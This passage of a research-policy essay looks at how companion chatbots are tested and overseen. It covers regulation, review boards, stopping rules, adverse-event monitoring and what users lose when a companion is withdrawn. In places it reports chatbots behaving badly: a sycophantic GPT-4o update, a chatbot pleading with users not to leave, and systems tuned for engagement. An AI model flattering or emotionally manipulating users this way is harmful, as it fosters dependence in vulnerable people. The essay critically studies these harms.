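In its *Order to File a Special Report* (2025), the FTC asked each company to describe features that "are designed to, or did or are likely to" make chats longer or more frequent. It also asked which harms the company had looked for before releasing each version, what thresholds it had used and who had approved the release. Honest answers would reveal a good deal about tests of warmth. But a company can answer every question and still run the next test without asking its users. Neither Chai nor the maker of Replika received an order, and the FTC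 doesn't seem to have published any findings yet. Its 2026 investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents is separate (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

California and New York regulate the companion chatbots themselves. Both states require companies to tell people in certain circumstances that they are talking to an AI, and to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. California adds protections for minors. These duties apply to both versions in an A/B test, so a company can't test dropping the suicide procedure for half its users. But if both versions comply, it may compare them without consent or review. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, points out that people can sue under the California law without waiting for a regulator. That might make companies more careful about what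 they test, but it might also make them reluctant to measure harm, because the measurements could become evidence in court.

The European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation, whether or not a company is running an experiment. It prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior if this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also forbids exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The ban covers a technique's effect as well as its purpose, whereas the DETOUR Act's consent rule for research depended on what a study was designed to do. A chatbot that begs a lonely teenager not to leave might violate the ban, but one with a somewhat friendlier tone almost certainly wouldn't. Someone who was harmed would have to show that the harm was significant.

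The same act has rules on testing AI in real-world conditions, including a requirement for informed consent, but they cover systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or education, before they go on the market. An ordinary companion chatbot isn't classed as high-risk, and most A/B tests involve a product that people already use. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people in the EU that they are dealing with an AI, but they don't have to say that there are two versions of it.

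| Law or proposal | Status in late 2026 | Does it cover an A/B test of warmth? |
|---|---|---|
| Common Rule | In force | Rarely, because of funding and the definition of research |
| Maryland's 2002 law | In force | Possibly, if the test counts as research |
| DETOUR Act | Defunct | It would have covered very large companies that set out to alter emotions |
| FTC inquiry | No published findings | Seven companies must describe their testing, but need no permission |
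| California and New York laws | In force | No, though both versions must comply |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | Only if a version is manipulative and likely to do significant harm |

### Should someone review every test?

The simplest proposal is to require outside review of every experiment on users. Companies couldn't avoid it by describing a test as product improvement, and nobody would have to guess in advance which changes will affect people's feelings.

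But companies run many tests. Chai, for example, delayed its chatbot's replies by one second and found that conversations became 3% shorter. A board that had to approve every such test would soon stop reading them carefully, and might approve one that needed closer review.

Strict rules could also lead companies to change their products without testing them. If a company needs approval to give a warmer chatbot to 1% of its users but not to give it to everyone, it can avoid the approval process by giving it to everyone. It might then compare this month with last month, which is a much worse way to measure the change's effect because other things will have changed too.

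Launching a new version untested could do far more damage than testing it. Suppose a warmer version makes one in every 1,000 users seriously dependent. A company that launches it untested to 500 million users will harm about 500,000 of them. If the company first gives it to 100,000 users and keeps another 100,000 on the old version, it will harm about 100. If 1% of users become dependent anyway, the company should see roughly 1,100 cases in the group with the warmer version and 1,000 in the other, a difference that chance would seldom produce. It can then drop the warmer version.

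The calculation only works if the company measures dependence and acts on what it finds. The GPT-4o test did neither, so it exposed people to the new model without protecting anyone. Little direct evidence shows how companies would respond to strict rules, since hardly any have faced them. Still, the incentive is clear enough that lawmakers should take it seriously.

The tests are badly needed. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found little evidence to support general causal claims about which design features do emotional harm, although it notes growing evidence of correlations. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists features that should be tested, including the lack of any natural end to a relationship and chatbots that make users feel protective of them. Companies are in the best position to run these tests, and a law that stopped them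 would leave it unclear which features cause harm.

### Should review cover only tests that affect emotion?

A narrower rule would require review when a test targets people's emotions or will foreseeably affect them. This fits the worry much better. The rule would cover a test in which a chatbot claims to miss its users, but not a test of a one-second delay.

Deciding what is foreseeable is difficult, especially when the company makes the decision. OpenAI wrote that it had expected the GPT-4o update to be "fairly subtle". But it also described its major updates to the model as focused on personality and helpfulness. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its testers were worried about the tone. An outsider with those facts would probably have sent the update for review.

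A list of changes that trigger review would leave less room for argument. A company might need review whenever it changes how a chatbot expresses feelings, flatters people, remembers them or says goodbye, and whenever it selects replies because they keep people talking. Tests on children or on people in crisis would always need it. This list would have covered Chai's reward model, both of Koko's projects and the GPT-4o update, but not the one-second delay. It would still miss some harmful changes, because changes that look harmless on their own can combine to have effects nobody expected, as OpenAI thinks happened with its update.

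It would also help to require review of the change itself rather than the experiment. A company would then need review before making its chatbot much warmer for millions of people, whether or not it randomized them. Skipping the test would no longer let the company avoid review, and a good test would be the easiest way to show reviewers that the change was safe. The American Institute for Boys and Men's *Synthetic companions, real risks* proposes something similar. It calls for platforms to show that emotionally adaptive companions support young people's development before these companions spread further, while regulators allow carefully governed experiments.

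The drawback is that this goes well beyond research ethics. Reviewers would in effect be licensing a chatbot's personality, and companies would object, with some justification, that books, games and television need no such permission. A more modest version might require review only above a certain number of users, and have reviewers check only whether the company has looked for harm using methods that could detect it.

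Consent is a separate matter from review. A company can't easily get detailed consent for every small test, and users who saw a pop-up before each one would learn to click without reading. But it could ask users once, outside the terms of service, whether they are willing to join tests of the chatbot's personality, and let them see afterward which tests they were in. To test anything like Jessie's pleading, which no company should release to all its users, it ought to recruit volunteers and use a proper consent form.

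### Is internal review with publication enough?

Companies generally prefer to review their own tests. This has advantages, since their staff understand the product, can decide in a day and can look at data they couldn't lawfully give to outsiders. If companies also published their methods and results, other people could spot what the reviewers had missed.

The GPT-4o case is the best evidence of how companies review these experiments in practice, and the evidence is mixed. Staff noticed that something was wrong but didn't have the authority to stop the launch, and the people who had that authority trusted the A/B test. OpenAI later published an unusually frank account that other companies could learn from, but only after the failure had become public. It might not have published one if the model had made a few thousand people more dependent and nobody had complained.

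Publication on its own doesn't protect the people in the test. Chai published its methods and even its data, but its paper shows no sign that anyone looked for harm. Companies also have a reason not to publish voluntarily, since Koko and Facebook both drew anger by announcing what they had done. Publication would therefore have to be compulsory and include tests that found nothing and tests that the company abandoned. Companies could publish the harms they measured, the number of people exposed and the results, and leave out the details of the model, since they will object to giving away trade secrets.

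The narrower form of outside review seems the best of the three proposals, with compulsory publication added. Outside reviewers could also come from a commercial board, despite its financial conflict, because even a paid board would have to put its questions in writing. Internal review would be enough for the other experiments.

### Who gets to study the data

Outside researchers mostly can't run these experiments because they can't change ChatGPT or Replika. In *AI Companions*, a September 2026 report from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, Hancock, Yang and colleagues called for deeper partnerships between companies and universities. They reason that companies have the real-world data, while academics have the independence and rigor that industry studies often lack. They ask academics to produce long-term evidence and shared benchmarks, companies to build safeguards and resist the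 incentive to maximize engagement, and policymakers to set standards for age checks and liability.

They also describe companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category". The British survey suggests that this is right, in which case rules for companion apps alone would not cover most of the tests that matter.

The report grew out of a November 2025 workshop that Stanford organized with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Two of the report's seven authors work at Anthropic, and OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Character.AI all sent people to the workshop. The first author, Jeffrey Hancock, also co-wrote the Facebook emotional contagion study. These ties don't make the recommendation wrong. Hancock has seen firsthand what can go wrong in such a partnership, and the companies brought knowledge that the other participants would have lacked. But companies and the academics who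 work with them both stand to gain from more partnerships, so it isn't surprising that they recommend them.

Stanford's summary of the report doesn't mention who would review the joint experiments, so a partnership could still avoid review the way the Facebook study did. A university could prevent this by agreeing to a partnership only if the whole project gets outside review, as the OpenAI and MIT trial did.

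Companies can also limit what outside researchers see. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a pilot in which Anthropic let three outside groups, including Stanford's SALT Lab, study its data. The groups wrote the questions, a system inside the company analyzed the conversations, and only aggregate findings left the company. This protects users' privacy well. But Anthropic chose the groups, one of which is led by Diyi Yang, another author of the Stanford report. And because users weren't assigned to different versions of Claude, the findings can show how people use Claude but not how a warmer Claude would affect them.

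Researchers who don't want to depend on a company have to ask its users for data instead. Yang's team did this in its study of Character.AI, described in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*. The team recruited more than 1,000 users, and 244 people donated their chats. Unlike Chai's users, these people chose to share their chats. But they are probably not typical, because anyone with an especially painful or embarrassing attachment has good reason to keep it private.

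## When should a participant be withdrawn or a whole trial stopped?

Reviewers do most of their work before an experiment begins, so once people are talking to the chatbot, someone has to notice if it is hurting them and have the authority to withdraw them or stop the trial. OpenAI's testers thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off, but they couldn't stop the launch. A research team can fail in the same way if it doesn't decide beforehand what would end the trial.

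Researchers can write stopping rules, which are conditions fixed in advance for withdrawing a participant or halting a trial. They also need a rule for interrupting a single conversation. They should interrupt a chat on much weaker evidence than they would need to end a trial, because a mistaken interruption causes someone a few awkward minutes, while a mistaken halt can waste the efforts of everyone who has already taken part.

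### Who should act, and how fast

The clearest reasons to interrupt a conversation are a participant mentioning suicide or the chatbot encouraging something dangerous. Software has to do this within seconds, because no clinician can watch hundreds of chats at once. *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh et al., 2026) describes a four-week study of two stress-support chatbots with 60 adults. The researchers instructed both chatbots to stop ordinary coaching if someone mentioned self-harm, suicide, abuse, violence or a medical emergency, and to direct that person to emergency services, local crisis resources or someone they trusted.

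Instructions like these can fail. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of chatbots built for mental health support. One of the chatbots, HopeBot, answered simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance. In another study, separate software detected such messages and sent prewritten crisis information, bypassing the language model. That design is safer because it still works when the chatbot misunderstands a message. An on-call clinician should then contact the participant, ideally within an hour.

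Withdrawing a person is a slower decision, since the signs usually build up over days. A clinician should make it within a day or so of the warning, after talking to the participant. One possible trigger is a depression questionnaire score that worsens by a set amount. That amount matters, because a team that reacted to any worsening would spend most of its time on people who were only slightly worse. In *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment*, 27.6% of the people given the app had a worse depression score after eight weeks, but only 7.9% had worsened by a clinically important amount.

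Withdrawing participants because of their depression scores also requires researchers to measure depression during the trial. Kirk and colleagues measured it only before and after their month-long trial, so they could not have withdrawn anyone partway through on the basis of a depression score. They did collect mood ratings before and after every emotional conversation, which could have given an earlier warning.

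Very heavy use is another possible trigger, at least where people can talk as long as they like. Choi, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Voice*, gave 26 people with eating disorders two support chatbots for ten days each. With one of the chatbots, participants averaged about five exchanges a day, but one person had 101 in a single day. That person may have been in crisis or may just have had a free evening. Heavy use, like a rising dependence score, is therefore a good reason to phone a participant but not to withdraw them.

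Researchers may need to halt an arm after a death or suicide attempt that the chatbot could have contributed to, or when one arm has clearly more bad outcomes than another. A software fault that makes the chatbot unsafe is a reason to halt every arm that uses that chatbot. The lead researcher should be able to pause a trial the same day, but people independent of the team should decide whether it restarts. A trial with five levels of warmth, like the British one, could continue without its warmest arm, but stopping one arm of a two-arm trial ends the comparison.

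### What counts as an adverse event

An adverse event is any harmful occurrence during a trial, whether or not the trial caused it. The most common ones in *Unguided bibliotherapy and digital self-help interventions based on cognitive behavioural therapy*, a trial with socially anxious students, were 11 fevers and nine colds. Researchers need to record even events that seem unrelated to self-help, because they will miss harms they didn't expect if they record only the events they blame on the treatment.

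Under international guidelines for clinical trials, an event is serious if it causes death, hospitalization, disability or a birth defect, or is otherwise medically important. According to *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*, the definition also covers events that would have had such results without intervention. For mental health treatments, researchers may also count new or worsening symptoms and a failure to improve.

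These definitions fit companion chatbots badly. Someone who sleeps four hours a night to keep chatting, or who stops seeing friends, might not meet any of them. Failure to improve means little when nobody offered the chatbot as a treatment. Researchers who study companion chatbots should add lost sleep, neglected work and withdrawal from other people to their list, and ask participants about them every week.

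They also need a comparison group to interpret what they find. About 3% to 10% of psychotherapy patients get worse during treatment, so some people will probably get worse in any long trial. In the smartphone app trial, 48 people who had the app reported suicidal thoughts at follow-up, but the rates were similar with the app (22.7%) and without it (24.4%).

Researchers have a poor record of reporting adverse events. None of the 21 studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed defined adverse events, and only two described a formal process for monitoring them. Most of the studies were small or early. The chatbots were meant for mental health support, where one would expect more care than in a study of friendly conversation.

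The problem predates generative AI. *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions* examined 23 completed trials registered before May 2022. Sixteen had published something about adverse events, but only six reported them in the main results paper. Six trials addressed how serious the events were, four addressed whether the treatment had caused them, and two addressed whether researchers had expected them.

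Even when a trial reports no adverse events, some may have occurred. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* found seven studies that reported none, and all seven described new or worsening symptoms that arguably should have counted. The review recommends that researchers who expect some people to get worse decide beforehand how large a change counts as an adverse event.

Deng and colleagues also reported no adverse events among their 102 users of role-play companions. But the moderation software they used in their analysis flagged 70 of the 17,305 exchanges for self-harm, and several people in the mildly distressed group had depression scores near or above the usual cutoff for moderate depression. Some of the flagged exchanges were probably fiction, and depression scores can rise for many reasons, so the researchers may have been right. Readers can't tell, because the paper doesn't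 define an adverse event.

### What monitoring has caught

In the British trial, participants could press a "Report Harm" button to end the session and alert the researchers, but they used it only for technical problems. Such a button is easy to add and gives people some control, but it may work worst for those who are most attached, because pressing it ends a conversation they want to continue.

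Choi and colleagues watched more closely, with two of them monitoring the chats every day, ready to step in if the content was life-threatening or encouraged self-harm, which never happened. They left misinformation uncorrected until the interviews afterward to see how people would handle it. That is a real scientific reason, but these participants had eating disorders, and a false claim about food could have hurt them in the meantime. It would have been safer to correct anything a clinician thought might affect how someone ate.

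Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, 2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. They gave 106 participants the chatbot, while the others waited for it (Dartmouth, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, 2025). Over four weeks, users sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours with the chatbot. Their symptoms improved more than the waiting group's.

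In one chatbot trial, staff had to step in 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies such as medical advice, or about once per thousand messages in total. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, the trial had excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis, so screening didn't remove the need for monitoring.

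The British participants were healthier and talked for less time, and half of them discussed only policy. But even at a tenth of the Therabot trial's rate of safety interventions per person, staff would have stepped in about 28 times. The harm button identified no such cases. Perhaps there were none, but the Therabot figures are a reason to doubt that a button would have detected them.

Later authors disagree about whether the Therabot trial had any adverse events. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* cites the trial as noting none, while Olisaeloka and colleagues count the inappropriate medical advice as one. Either could be right, depending on how an adverse event is defined, so researchers should publish their definition along with the count.

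Software can reduce the work of monitoring participants. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot in which 8% of participants set off at least one automatic alert. A clinician promptly reviewed every alert, and none met the team's threshold for a phone call. The researchers had deliberately made the software oversensitive, which is sensible when a false alarm takes a clinician a few minutes and a missed emergency could lead to a death. They had also excluded people with suicidal thoughts, so a trial that included them would need more staff.

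However thorough a safety check is, it can protect participants only if it happens during the trial. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports a trial of a version of the chatbot Woebot. Researchers reviewed all the generated text after the trial and found no failures of the guardrails they had set. Their review is useful for the next trial, but it came too late to protect anyone in this one. The finding also depends on what the guardrails covered. Olisaeloka and colleagues note that the Woebot researchers recorded four instances of undesired behavior, including a message that endorsed being hungover.

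None of these methods is good at finding a person whose chats are cheerful but whose life is getting worse. In *Conversing with Objects toward Fluid Human and Artificial Identities during Life Transitions*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2026) met each of their 12 participants after the first week of a two-week chatbot study to ask about their experiences and wellbeing. Researchers running a large trial can't easily meet 2,000 participants, but they can phone those whose questionnaire answers or habits have changed.

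### The privacy cost of reading chats

Close monitoring means strangers read intimate conversations. On average, participants in the British trial rated their comfort in sharing personal thoughts with the chatbot at 68 out of 100, the highest of the attachment measures. Many would presumably feel less comfortable if they pictured a researcher reading those thoughts.

That discomfort can also make monitoring less safe. Someone who fears a phone call may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, and the researchers will know less than if they had promised more privacy. People who strongly object to having their chats read may never join. Choi and colleagues enrolled only people who agreed to share their chat logs. This was honest, but their results may not apply to people with more to hide.

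Reading every conversation is also impractical in a large trial. The British participants had about 2,000 conversations every weekday, which would take 67 hours a day to read at two minutes each. Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that full review can work outside small studies, and suggest using software to pick out risky conversations for a person to read.

The choice of what to flag largely determines how much privacy people lose. In the study by Deng and colleagues, a reader who looked only at the self-harm flags would have seen 70 exchanges. Adding the violence flags would have brought in another 1,658, many of them probably from invented stories. Software that flags self-harm and sudden changes in a person's behavior seems a fair compromise for most trials. The reader could see the flagged exchange and a few messages before it, and the team could record who opened what. But in a small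 trial of people who are already ill, the risk is high enough to justify reading every conversation.

Participants need to know how quickly a person will see what they write. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* warns that people may use a chatbot as a crisis service instead of contacting a professional. Participants who believe that someone is watching may treat a suicidal message they send as a call for help and wait for an answer. A team that reads chats only the next morning should tell participants so clearly.

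### Data monitoring boards

Someone has to compare the arms while the trial is running, because alerts about individuals won't show whether one version of the chatbot is doing more harm than another. The researchers shouldn't do this themselves, because they want to finish the study and knowing the early results could affect how they treat participants.

Drug trials often have a data monitoring board, a small group independent of the researchers that usually includes a statistician and clinicians. The board sees the results for each arm at planned times and advises the team to continue, change the trial or stop. An ethics board doesn't usually compare the arms as results come in. Kirk and colleagues mention no data monitoring board in their main text. A month-long trial designed to produce attachment in some participants probably needs one, though a ten-minute study doesn't. If a company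 makes the chatbot, no member of the monitoring board should work for that company.

Comparing the arms before a trial ends, called interim analysis, can increase the chance of a false alarm. Researchers commonly call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If they check twice and stop whenever the difference is significant, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 8%. With five checks, it is about 14%. To prevent this, statisticians require stronger evidence at each check.

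Suppose a trial will give 800 people a warm chatbot and 800 a neutral one, and that the board looks once halfway through and once at the end. At the first look, 20 of 400 people in the warm arm have deteriorated badly, compared with 8 of 400 in the neutral arm. The rates are 5% and 2%, and the rate for both arms together is 3.5%. The board divides the difference between the arms by the amount it would typically vary by chance:

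z = (0.05 − 0.02) ÷ √(0.035 × 0.965 × (1/400 + 1/400)) = 0.03 ÷ 0.013 ≈ 2.3

In a trial with a single look, a z above 1.96 would be significant. With two looks, significance depends on which boundary the researchers chose beforehand. The table compares the three most common boundaries, which are named after the statisticians who proposed them. Its last two columns show how often each would stop the warm arm at the halfway look, first if the warm chatbot is no worse than the neutral one and then if the true rates are 5% and 2%.

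| Boundary | z needed halfway | Decision at z = 2.3 | Stops if warmth is harmless | Stops if the harm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 2.18 | Stop | 1.5% | 55% |
| O'Brien-Fleming | 2.80 | Continue | 0.3% | 31% |
| Haybittle-Peto | 3.00 | Continue | 0.1% | 24% |

Pocock's method uses the same threshold at both looks, so the final result also has to reach 2.18. The other two methods are strict at the first look and keep the final threshold close to the usual 1.96. They suit researchers who mainly want a clear answer at the end, but here they would usually let a trial continue even if the warm chatbot more than doubled the rate of bad outcomes.

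A board should not use these numbers as a substitute for judgment. If 19 people in the warm arm had deteriorated instead of 20, z would have been 2.15 and the trial could have continued even under Pocock's boundary. The board should also ask what happened to those people and whether the other measures show a similar pattern.

An early review of the data can prevent people from being exposed only if some participants haven't started yet. If all 1,600 start on the same day, a board that meets four weeks later is too late to prevent anyone's exposure. Researchers should therefore enroll people in waves, even though this makes the trial longer.

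### Should harm need less proof than benefit?

There is a good case for stopping a warm arm on weaker evidence than a board would need to declare a treatment a success. If researchers end a drug trial too early because the drug seems to work, doctors may give thousands of patients something useless. Participants lose very little if researchers withdraw a warm chatbot that wrongly seems harmful, since they can easily find a similar product elsewhere. In the example, continuing would give another 400 people the warm chatbot, and if the early rates are right, about 12 more of them would deteriorate badly than with the neutral one.

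The main argument against stopping a trial early is that its result may persuade nobody. Early results that cross a stopping boundary tend to exaggerate the true effect, because chance helped them cross it. A company could dismiss a z of 2.3 as chance and keep selling the warm chatbot to millions. By that reasoning, allowing the 12 extra cases might prevent thousands. The early participants have also already borne the risk, and an unclear result wastes some of their contribution.

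This is a serious objection, but a board can stop an arm without proof of harm. It can stop giving people the warm chatbot because the evidence is worrying, and the researchers can then report that they have strong grounds for suspicion but not proof. The people in the second wave did not volunteer to get worse so that a company would find the result harder to dismiss. Other researchers could look for the harm among people who already use such products.

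Stopping for harm should require less proof than stopping for benefit, though more than a vague suspicion. A z-score boundary of about 2.18 for harm seems reasonable, since at the halfway analysis it would stop only about one in 70 warm-chatbot arms that are in fact harmless. There is little reason to stop early for benefit, because people don't need a friendlier chatbot as urgently as dying patients need a cancer drug that works.

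### What a lack of serious events proves

Kirk and colleagues don't give a count of serious adverse events in their main text. If there were none among the 1,996 people who talked to the chatbot, that would be reassuring, but the true rate could still be above zero.

If each person has a probability p of a serious event, the chance of seeing none among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,996 people, p is about 0.0015, so seeing no serious events in the trial would be compatible with a rate of up to about 1.5 per 1,000 people, or 15,000 among 10 million users.

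The limit for warm chatbots is weaker because only about 800 participants had one. Seeing no events among 800 people is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4 per 1,000. For the roughly 400 who discussed their emotions with a warm chatbot, the compatible rate rises to 7.5 per 1,000.

All these calculations assume that the researchers would have seen every event. If they would have noticed only half, the limits double. They could have missed events among the 176 people who had at least one conversation but did not reach the final session. Most of these people were probably busy or bored, but someone in a psychiatric hospital would also have stopped replying.

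How researchers count missing participants can change a trial's results considerably. *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents* describes a trial in which 3% of the treated participants who finished had deteriorated, or 12.1% if everyone missing was assumed to have deteriorated too. That assumption is far too pessimistic for most trials, but it shows how much a low rate can depend on who answered. Researchers should try to reach everyone who drops out, even if only to ask whether they have been in the hospital.

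### Can dependence stop a trial that measures dependence?

A trial of warm chatbots may be designed to measure emotional dependence, and participants may have accepted that risk. If the researchers stop as soon as dependence rises, they will not learn how much further it would have risen.

A trial can use dependence both as its main result and as a reason to stop. Trials of heart drugs often count deaths as their main result, and they also stop if too many people die in one arm. A board can treat dependence the same way if it counts only cases severe enough to matter. By the end of the British trial, the 6-point difference in separation distress was statistically strong enough to cross all three stopping boundaries, but few people would think it a reason to stop. A board should count the people in each arm who have very high dependence scores and also report harm to their daily lives.

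Withdrawing individuals is more likely to distort the results than stopping the whole trial. Suppose 90 of 100 people with a warm chatbot score 1.5 on a five-point dependence scale and the other ten score 4.5. The average is 1.8. If the researchers withdraw the ten and drop their data, the average falls to 1.5, and the chatbot appears to have had no effect if the comparison group also averages 1.5. The researchers can avoid this by keeping the scores that led to each withdrawal, continuing to send those people questionnaires, and reporting the number of withdrawals in each arm as one of the trial's results.

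A high dependence score alone should lead only to a phone call, because taking the chatbot away may cause distress. Withdrawal makes more sense if researchers learn on the call that the person is losing sleep, missing work or avoiding other people because of the chatbot.

### A sample stopping plan

The plan below is for the invented trial of 1,600 adults, who join in two equal waves. The first wave finishes its four weeks before the second begins. Each participant talks to a warm or a neutral chatbot for about ten minutes every weekday. Every Monday, participants complete the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, scored from 0 to 27. From the second Monday, they also complete a dependence scale, scored from 1 to 5.

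| What happens | Response | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A participant writes about suicide, or the chatbot encourages self-harm | End the chat, show crisis contacts and phone the participant | Software, then the on-call clinician | Seconds for the software, an hour for the call |
| A participant reports thoughts of suicide or self-harm on the PHQ-9 | Phone the participant | On-call clinician | Same day |
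| PHQ-9 rises by 5 points, dependence rises by 1 point, or chats exceed an hour a day for three days | Phone and ask about sleep, work and other people | On-call clinician | Next day |
| PHQ-9 rises by at least 5 points and reaches 15, or a call reveals serious harm to daily life | Withdraw the participant from the chatbot, unless this seems likely to make things worse | Clinician, after hearing the participant's view | Same day as the call |
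| A participant dies, attempts suicide or enters a psychiatric hospital | Pause the arm, or both arms if they may share the cause | Lead researcher pauses, monitoring board decides whether to restart | Same day for the pause, three days for the decision |
| The first wave finishes | Compare how many people in each arm met the conditions for withdrawal, and stop the warm arm if z reaches 2.18 | Monitoring board | Before the second wave starts |

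Researchers often treat a rise of 5 points on the PHQ-9 as clinically important, and moderately severe depression starts at a score of 15. The limits for dependence and daily use are guesses, because nobody has established what level is dangerous. A pilot could show how many people would cross those limits.

The workload looks manageable. If 8% of participants had a large enough rise in their depression score, as in the smartphone app trial, the clinician would make about 128 such calls over the eight weeks, or 16 a week. The dependence and usage limits would add more. The questionnaires go out on Mondays so that staff can follow up during the week. Kirk and colleagues gave their weekly questions on Fridays, so a worrying answer would wait over the weekend unless someone was on duty.

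The clinician shouldn't know which chatbot a participant has. A clinician who expects warm chatbots to cause trouble might withdraw people from that arm more readily, creating a difference between the arms that the board would then see. A clinician who reads a flagged chat may still be able to guess the arm, so the board should also compare PHQ-9 scores between arms, separately from withdrawals.

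Participants who stop using the chatbot for any reason on this list keep their full pay, so that they have no financial reason to hide symptoms. The researchers should publish the plan before the trial starts and afterward report how often each rule applied in each arm, including the rules that nobody triggered.

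## What is owed to participants when the chatbot is taken away?

A trial that makes people attached to a chatbot eventually has to take the chatbot away from them. Stopping early for safety can make the loss harder, because someone a clinician withdraws for being very dependent will probably miss the chatbot more than most participants, and gets less warning than those who finish. Researchers therefore need to plan the ending before the trial starts, including what to do if they have to end someone's access within a day.

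### The goodbye task

Kirk and colleagues used the end of their trial to test participants' attachment. After finishing the last questionnaires, participants could leave at once or stay, in their own time, to say goodbye to the chatbot before the servers shut down.

About 44% of participants said goodbye. Their separation distress averaged 65.6 out of 100, compared with 35.9 among those who left without saying it, so the choice seems to reflect attachment. Some of the goodbyes were probably just politeness, since people also say "please" and "thank you" to machines. But politeness alone wouldn't explain why the odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. This comparison wasn't randomized, however.

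Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm chatbot, but also fairly common with the coldest. Participants then rated how they felt toward the AI, and 15.8% of those who had said goodbye to the coldest chatbot felt worse, several times the share at any other setting. Each setting had about 400 participants, only some of whom said goodbye, so this was probably 25 to 30 people. They had used their own time to say goodbye and presumably got a stiff, formal reply. Half of all participants had a chatbot with no record of their earlier conversations, which must have felt odd when saying goodbye after twenty chats.

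These ratings measure people's feelings toward the AI a few minutes after the conversation, so they can't show whether anyone was still upset the following week.

Besides the debriefing, participants received a reading list of books, news articles and blogs. Those who discussed their emotions had also received weekly health information from the National Health Service. These materials might help someone understand why they missed the chatbot, but are less useful to someone who needs to talk to a person about it. Kirk and colleagues asked participants whether they expected to miss the AI, and could easily have followed up a week later with those who said yes.

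### What happens when people lose an established companion

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's maker, Luka, then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning. People could still talk to their companions, but when they flirted, the chatbot answered "let's change the subject." *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo et al., 2024) reports that users did not know why this had happened or how long it would last, and that moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24, Luka let people who had joined before February switch back to the earlier version.

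The researchers compared Reddit posts from before and after the change. A later version of the research added ChatGPT users' reactions to GPT-5, which replaced the warmer GPT-4o in August 2025. The team classified 54,861 posts from the 30 days before and after each update, according to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), an article for Harvard's news site.

| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
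| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". De Freitas adds that people who saw the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to long for the old version.

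De Freitas and colleagues think people grieve because they believe the original companion no longer exists, even though the app still works. If so, an update meant as an improvement could hurt as much as losing a feature, and offering people their old companion back should help. The team designed an experiment to test each prediction. According to *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), the later version included seven surveys with 1,452 participants alongside the posts.

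The percentages in the table measure shares of posts, not shares of users. An unpopular update brings angry users to a forum and gives contented ones little reason to write, so the share of negative posts can triple even if the number of unhappy users doesn't. Both versions of the research also draw on the same Replika update, so they aren't independent findings.

Jaime Banks studied the 2023 closure of the companion app Soulmate, collecting written answers from 58 users around the time of the shutdown. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports her findings that people often described the loss as a death, literal or metaphorical, and that many tried to rebuild their companion on another platform. Soulmate had given them about a week's notice but no help moving.

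Do and colleagues also made the broadest comparison so far, covering 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or closed a chatbot that people used for companionship. The company explained the change adequately beforehand in only ten cases and offered practical help, such as a way to export conversations, in only eight. For 19 of the cases, they used software to detect signs of distress in about 7 million Reddit posts and comments, posted from 90 days before the change to 14 days after.

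After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal feelings rose by about 11%, though the margin of error for the second estimate includes zero. The immediate increase in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% larger when the change took away something people relied on for the relationship. The increase in the odds of loneliness was 49% larger when the company offered no practical help, but this estimate rests on few cases, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 108%.

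### Would the end of a trial hurt as much?

Most participants almost certainly wouldn't feel the loss of the chatbot as strongly as Replika users did. Replika users chose their companions, and about half were in romantic relationships with them. The British participants spent at most a few hours with a chatbot that researchers had assigned, and they knew the study would last four weeks. They could also easily find a replacement, since commercial chatbots were nearly as warm as the version that produced the most attachment.

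The Reddit figures also suggest that people react more strongly when the bond is closer. The share of negative posts rose by 25 percentage points on the Replika forum but by only 13 on the ChatGPT one, where many people use the chatbot only for work. The comparison is rough because OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance, while Luka gave no warning. Still, someone who has debated UK policy with a chatbot for a month is probably closer to the average ChatGPT user than to someone who considers Replika a spouse.

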